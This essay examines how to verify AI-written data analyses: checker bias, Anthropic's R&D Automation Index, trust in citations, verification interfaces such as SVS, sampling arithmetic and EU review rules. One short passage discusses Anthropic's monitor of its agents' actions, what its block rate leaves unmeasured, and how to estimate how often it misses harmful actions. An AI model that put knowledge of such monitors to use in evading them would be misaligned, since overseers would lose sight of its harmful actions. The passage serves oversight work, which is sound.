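A labelled sample also has to contain the kinds of mistakes the checker will later need to catch. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 claims wrong, and the checker caught 80% of the errors in a sample of texts by other writers. At that rate, it would miss two of the ten. But if five of the ten come from a misunderstanding the checker shares, it will miss those five and catch four of the others, leaving six errors. Shared misunderstandings are most likely when the same model writes and checks.

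Dubois and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 on models that favour their own outputs or those of similar models when grading. They add that the bias varies between datasets, so researchers should measure it on their own data. This is indirect evidence about fact-checking, because a model that gives its own writing a higher grade may still notice a false number in it.

More direct evidence comes from the agent that won KDD Cup 2026, which voted over repeated runs on which tables it needed. It sometimes left out the same table in every round, so running it again didn't reveal the omission.

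The obvious remedy is to use a checker from another company. The guide recommends comparing several models, because their disagreements show which cases are unclear. In the paper by Ma and colleagues, for example, a second model sorted the same errors by cause and got different shares. Without that second result, readers couldn't see that the shares are uncertain.

Different models can still agree on a wrong answer. In *AIRepr*, at least 12 of the 15 pairs combined two different models, and the pairs still reproduced many wrong analyses. Different models also fail together when they lack the same information, as CAISI's reviewers did before they received the test designers' solutions.

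Another remedy is to have ordinary programs do as much of the work as possible. A program that reruns a query isn't biased toward anyone's writing, although it will repeat any wrong definition in the query. The two remedies work well together. A model from another company can write a query from the published sentence without seeing the original query. A program then runs both queries, and a person reviews the cases where the results differ.

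### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on models assessing a model of their own kind.

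Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic derived the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages.

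It reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The 90% includes the 26%, so about 64% or more was at AL3 itself. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude leads 26% and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which readers could easily mistake for separate shares.

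An outsider can check the definitions and this arithmetic, but can't repeat the ratings without the internal records. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also a matter of judgement, so two people could read the same Slack thread and disagree about whether an engineer was directing Claude closely or only supervising it.

If Anthropic used the same method for both months, a constant tendency to overrate Claude can't account for most of the 26%. A rating model that wrongly raised 10% of all lower-level work to AL4 would have rated about 10% or more of the work AL4 in February, but the February figure was less than 1%.

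The index could be wrong if the rater's errors change with the data. By August, far more of the work may have been close to the boundary between the two levels, where a generous rater makes most of its mistakes. Staff may also have started to write about Claude differently, or Claude may have written more of the records itself. These are only possibilities, but ruling them out requires hand-made labels from both months.

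According to Mint, Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. At this scale, people can't check everything themselves. But the share of actions blocked doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor missed. To estimate the share of harmful actions it misses, Anthropic could plant known harmful actions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor stops.

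### What would settle the 26%

An outside team could draw 200 pieces of work at random and have at least two people rate each one without seeing the model's rating. If the true share is 26%, a sample of that size would usually come within six percentage points of it, which is easily close enough to distinguish 26% from 10%. Repeating this for February would show whether the rater's errors had changed, and having another company's model rate the same sample would show whether Claude rates its own work unusually highly.

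The people who did the work could add details missing from the records, but general impressions from staff aren't enough. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey about model use. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Asking an engineer about a specific task they recently directed should give a more reliable answer.

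Telemetry could also help, as it did for the Claude Code sessions. It could show how often a person stepped in during a task or rewrote Claude's code, but not who had the idea for the experiment.

Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to release. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the available evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor measures such as the index, and to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

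An assessment from November 2026 shows some of what such access can achieve. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. This fits a rise in AI-led work but doesn't confirm the 26%, because the estimate measures the speed of progress rather than the share of work that Claude leads.

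Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

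That argument is much weaker when applied to a validation of the index. A table comparing human and model ratings at each level in February and August wouldn't reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic could publish it while keeping every Slack message private, and readers could use the error rates to correct the 26% themselves.

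## Do people check, and does giving them the sources help?

Stored queries and links to sources protect readers only if someone uses them. The best evidence on how often people do comes from ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing data that 900 US adults agreed to share. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Some results pages began with an AI Overview, a summary by Google's model that links to its sources. People clicked one of those links in 1% of visits to those pages, as Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when a summary appeared and in 15% when it didn't.

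The Decoder's headline describes the 1% as a share of users, but Pew counted visits. Someone who sees a summary on 100 visits and opens a source on one of them has clicked on only 1% of visits, so the share of people who ever open a source could be much higher.

The drop from 15% to 8% also doesn't show how much the summaries discourage clicking, because the kinds of searches that get a summary differ from those that don't. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in late 2024. Google showed an AI summary for 49% of questions, but for only 4% of searches for a particular website, which nearly always end in a click.

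Many searches don't need checking, and someone who has to act on a business report would probably check more often. But given the 1% figure, a publisher can't assume readers will find a bad citation.

### Do citations raise trust?

Two experiments from March 2024 tested whether people trust an answer more when it has citations. In the smaller one, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

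Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five is small enough to be chance.

The evidence that random citations raise trust is weaker than Ding and colleagues claim in their abstract. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, they found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that random ones scored 0.27 points below relevant ones. Random citations were therefore only about 0.13 points better than none, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The paper's only direct comparison covers random citations that participants had checked, and answers with those citations earned no more trust than answers without citations.

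Checking was rare here too. Ding and colleagues counted a check when a participant moved the mouse over a link, which showed its address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%, and 58% of those who saw citations never checked any. Some of these checks may have been accidental, since a mouse can easily pass over a row of five links. Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked those answers because they already doubted them. Those who uncovered a random citation didn't rate the chatbot's later answers significantly lower.

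Li and Aral's experiment was much larger, with 4,927 US adults. Each read nine answers collected from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 1.5% of the scale's length. The effect is small but probably real, since it remained significant in a second test that reshuffled who had been in which group.

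Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated. In their experiment, answers with a faulty reference scored only 0.02 points lower than the originals, a difference that could be due to chance. But they replaced just one reference per answer, in seven of the nine answers. In the other two, the original references were already faulty, so both versions had the same problem. The experiment shows that a single bad reference hardly affects trust, but not that a list of only bad references would be equally convincing.

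### What analysts look at

People who work with data are better at checking and have more reason to do it. In 2023, Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts at a large software company review work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a tool that writes and runs code to analyse data. The analysts could read the model's explanation, open its code, and sort and filter the original table and every intermediate table.

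Analysts often began by examining what the model had done, and turned to the data once something seemed wrong. They used the tables to confirm what a step in the code did, and used the code to understand strange values in the tables.

Reading the model's explanation first is quick, but some errors don't show up in it. In one task, the model was asked for the five top-rated Nivea products and left out everything listed under "Nivea Men". An explanation such as "I selected the Nivea products and sorted them by rating" would sound right and match the code. An analyst would have to look through the brand names in the data to notice the omission. In another task, the model counted rows of bookings as if each were a separate flight. The repeated flight codes are obvious in the table, but not in an explanation such as "I counted the incoming flights".

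In the training exercise, the model's code sorted a column of age ranges as text to find the lowest age. A text sort puts "11–15" before "6–10" because 1 comes before 6. The code uses an ordinary command for finding a minimum, so a reader would need to know how the column stores ages to spot the error.

Gu and colleagues wanted to see how analysts work, not to measure how many errors they find, so the study doesn't provide a detection rate for other reviewers. The researchers also encouraged care by warning participants that the output might contain mistakes and by deliberately including one in the training exercise. A manager who receives a finished dashboard gets no such warning and usually can't open the intermediate tables.

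### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes the theory that an AI's explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The paper counts an explanation as helpful only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. It gives much less weight to whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer.

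Their main example is a maze. The AI claims that there is a way out, and the person has to decide whether that is true. Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze. If the AI draws its path, the person only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The path can only confirm the claim, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

When checking is this easy, even a poor assistant is useful. Suppose an AI identifies 10% of images correctly and a person identifies 80%. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept those answers and work out the rest alone. Together they identify 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% of images correctly.

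Many explanations don't make checking easier. For example, an AI might judge a film review to be positive and highlight the phrases that influenced its judgment, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights may accurately show the AI's reasoning, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible, so the person has to read all of it to check the judgment.

Fok and Weld compare this theory with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. A stricter test would classify the explanations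 before running the experiments.

The theory fits the findings on citations fairly well. A link to a long web page saves the reader a search but not the reading, so checking still takes a lot of work and few people do it. But effort can't be the only reason. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, moving the mouse over a link took about a second and could have exposed many of the random citations, yet participants didn't do it for nine in ten answers. Making checks easier helps only people who decide to check, and it doesn't guarantee that they check better. Readers tested by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues worked faster with links to the data but found no more errors.

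A variation on the maze shows why one citation is often not enough. The maze now has three exits, and the AI names the nearest one and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is open but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld expect that people would do better if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, though they haven't tested this. The claim "time-outs were the most common failure" has the same problem. A citation to the timed-out runs shows that they exist, but the reader also needs the counts for every other kind of failure.

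### Showing readers where to look

Xu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) that access to sources doesn't tell readers which parts of a summary are likely to be wrong. In ChatGPT and NotebookLM (Google's tool for working with a set of documents), citations in the text lead to a list of sources at the side, but the reader has to guess which sentences need checking. Their system, Summary Verification Space (SVS), uses a model to mark the doubtful ones. The model, GPT-5.1 in the version they tested, labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and cites the passages behind the label.

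SVS colours the background of each summary sentence to show its mix of labels. In one example, a sentence about Hurricane Harvey is partly green for "supported" and partly red for "contradicted". Clicking the sentence splits it into two claims. One source supports the first, that the storm strengthened quickly over unusually warm water. The second describes Harvey as a Category 5 storm with 130 mph winds when it reached Texas, but another source gives Category 4. SVS folds away most of the surrounding text, so the reader can go straight to the highlighted passages.

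SVS also arranges the source documents on a large canvas, in one of two layouts. For the summary-guided layout, SVS measures how close in meaning each source sentence is to each summary sentence, and puts the documents with the strongest match nearest the summary. A document's height depends on which part of the summary it matches, which SVS calculates as a weighted average:

μ = Σ j × w(j) / Σ w(j)

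Here j is the number of a summary sentence and w(j) is the document's best match with that sentence. A document with a match of 0.8 for sentence 1 and 0.2 for sentence 3 gets (1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 1.4, so it appears near the top. But the average can mislead, because a document that matches sentences 1 and 5 equally well gets a 3 even if it contains nothing about sentence 3.

The source-guided layout groups documents by subject and places a dot for each summary sentence near the documents it matches best. A group without dots may be a subject that the summary left out. In an example with 30 business and 30 science articles, the dots gathered around the business articles, and a group of 26 science articles had almost no coverage. Checking the summary's citations one by one wouldn't have revealed this gap.

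### What the SVS study tested

Xu and colleagues compared the two layouts with a plain ranked list of documents. Their 18 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, each did ten tasks with each arrangement. The sources were three collections of 60 news articles.

| | Ranked list | Source-guided | Summary-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.33 | 8.61 | 8.61 |
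| Time in minutes | 12.25 | 10.68 | 8.24 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 6.24 | 6.31 |
| Mental demand | 4.11 | 2.83 | 2.17 |
| Physical demand | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.83 |

Both layouts clearly improved accuracy. Participants were also significantly faster with the summary-guided layout than with the list, but the time they saved with the source-guided layout could be due to chance. They liked that a document's position showed how relevant it was to the summary, though several found the source-guided layout abstract.

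The gains came mostly from tasks that involved finding relevant material. Two of these, naming the topics in the collection and estimating how many documents covered a given topic, accounted for more than half of the improvement in accuracy. Each collection combined two unrelated subjects, such as crime and sport, which probably made the groups easier to see than in a set of documents about a single company.

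The layouts made little difference on the three of ten tasks that were about whether the sources supported the summary. On one of these, three more of the 18 participants found a contradicted claim with the source-guided layout, but that could be chance, given how many comparisons Xu and colleagues made. Neither layout significantly improved accuracy on the other two.

These results don't test the main argument, that readers need help finding the doubtful sentences. The coloured labels provide that help, but participants with the ranked list also had the labels, along with highlighted evidence. A direct test would need another group with only ordinary citations. Participants could also find a contradicted claim by reading the model's label, so the study doesn't show whether they would notice an incorrect label.

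Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the model's quality. If the model misses an error, the sentence turns green, so reviewers should also check some green sentences at random.

Li and Aral's experiment gives some evidence that coloured marks affect readers' trust. One group saw answers with orange marks on statements that had conflicting evidence online. Some of these answers also had green marks on statements with valid references. Average trust in this group was 0.16 points lower than for unmarked answers, and answers with only orange marks scored 0.34 points below those with both colours. If the two versions were equally common, orange marks alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, more than three times the effect of adding references, and answers with both colours scored about the same as unmarked ones. Li and Aral, however, describe the reduction as uniform.

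Lower trust was reasonable, because the orange statements were disputed. But this group spent less time on the answers than people who saw no marks. The marks didn't make readers more thorough, perhaps because these answers had no links to follow.

### How many claims to check

Reviewers who can't check everything need to know what a sample can tell them. Suppose 5% of the claims in a very long report are wrong. A randomly chosen claim then has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that 59 of them are all right is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A reviewer who checks 59 random claims therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. For any share p of wrong claims, the required number is

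n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim in the sample. A reviewer who recognises only half of them would need to check 119 claims instead of 59. To estimate a reviewer's detection rate, a colleague can plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewer finds. This estimate is rough with only twenty planted errors. If the reviewer finds ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

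Checking only a sample of the claims saves little work when a report is short. VeriGraph's report on card payments had 33 final claims. If two of them were wrong, a reviewer would have to check 26 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only one was wrong, the reviewer would have to check 32. It makes more sense to check all 33.

If a careful reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 59 claims, the error rate is probably below 5%, but a collection of 1,000 claims could still contain dozens of errors. If the reviewer does find an error, the next step is to look for its cause. For example, if one percentage ignores survey weights, that is a reason to recheck every other percentage from the same survey.

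The sample has to be random because people tend to pick claims that look odd or are easy to check, and so miss errors that look plausible. But random selection gives important claims no priority, so a reviewer should first check every claim that a decision depends on, then sample from the rest.

### Looking at data that no claim cites

Even checking all 33 claims won't reveal evidence the report left out. To find it, a reader has to search the underlying data separately, starting with records the report doesn't cite.

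Suppose a summary of 1,000 transcripts cites 40 of them. A reviewer can draw 59 at random from the other 960 and read them. If a problem that the summary doesn't mention occurs in at least 5% of the 960, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of seeing it. It's better to write down what stands out before reading the summary, because the summary's categories influence what a reader notices.

Large omissions take much less work to find. In the SVS example, the summary neglected a group of 26 documents out of 60. Someone who read five of the 60 at random would have had about a 95% chance of reading at least one from that group. The map is still useful because it shows that the neglected documents form a large group with a shared subject.

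To check a table, a reviewer can recalculate the main result using a breakdown that isn't in the report, such as sales by product or month if the report gives them by region. The reviewer should choose the breakdown before seeing the results, since anyone who tries enough breakdowns will find one that seems to contradict the report. This check can't reveal records that are missing from the database.

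### Rules that rely on human review

Under some rules, human review can replace a warning to readers. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, but anyone who relies on the exemption should check for later amendments.

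Article 50 doesn't specify what the reviewer has to examine. An editor who reads for style and one who opens every source could both call their work review. Deloitte's staff reviewed the citations that AI tools had completed for the Australian report but still missed invented works.

The exemption has a reasonable basis, because editorial responsibility gives someone a reason to be careful. The label it replaces may also have little effect. Li and Aral gave two groups the same text and told only one of them that AI had written it. The group that believed the text wasn't AI-generated trusted it 0.04 points more, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the second test. Readers would therefore lose little if a careful check replaced the label, but a quick read for style wouldn't help them.

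A stricter rule could require publishers to keep a record of each review. The record would list which claims the reviewer checked, how they chose them, what they compared them with and which errors they found. If the reviewer also looked at data that the text doesn't cite, the record would describe that too. A regulator could then tell whether an editor opened the sources or only corrected the prose.
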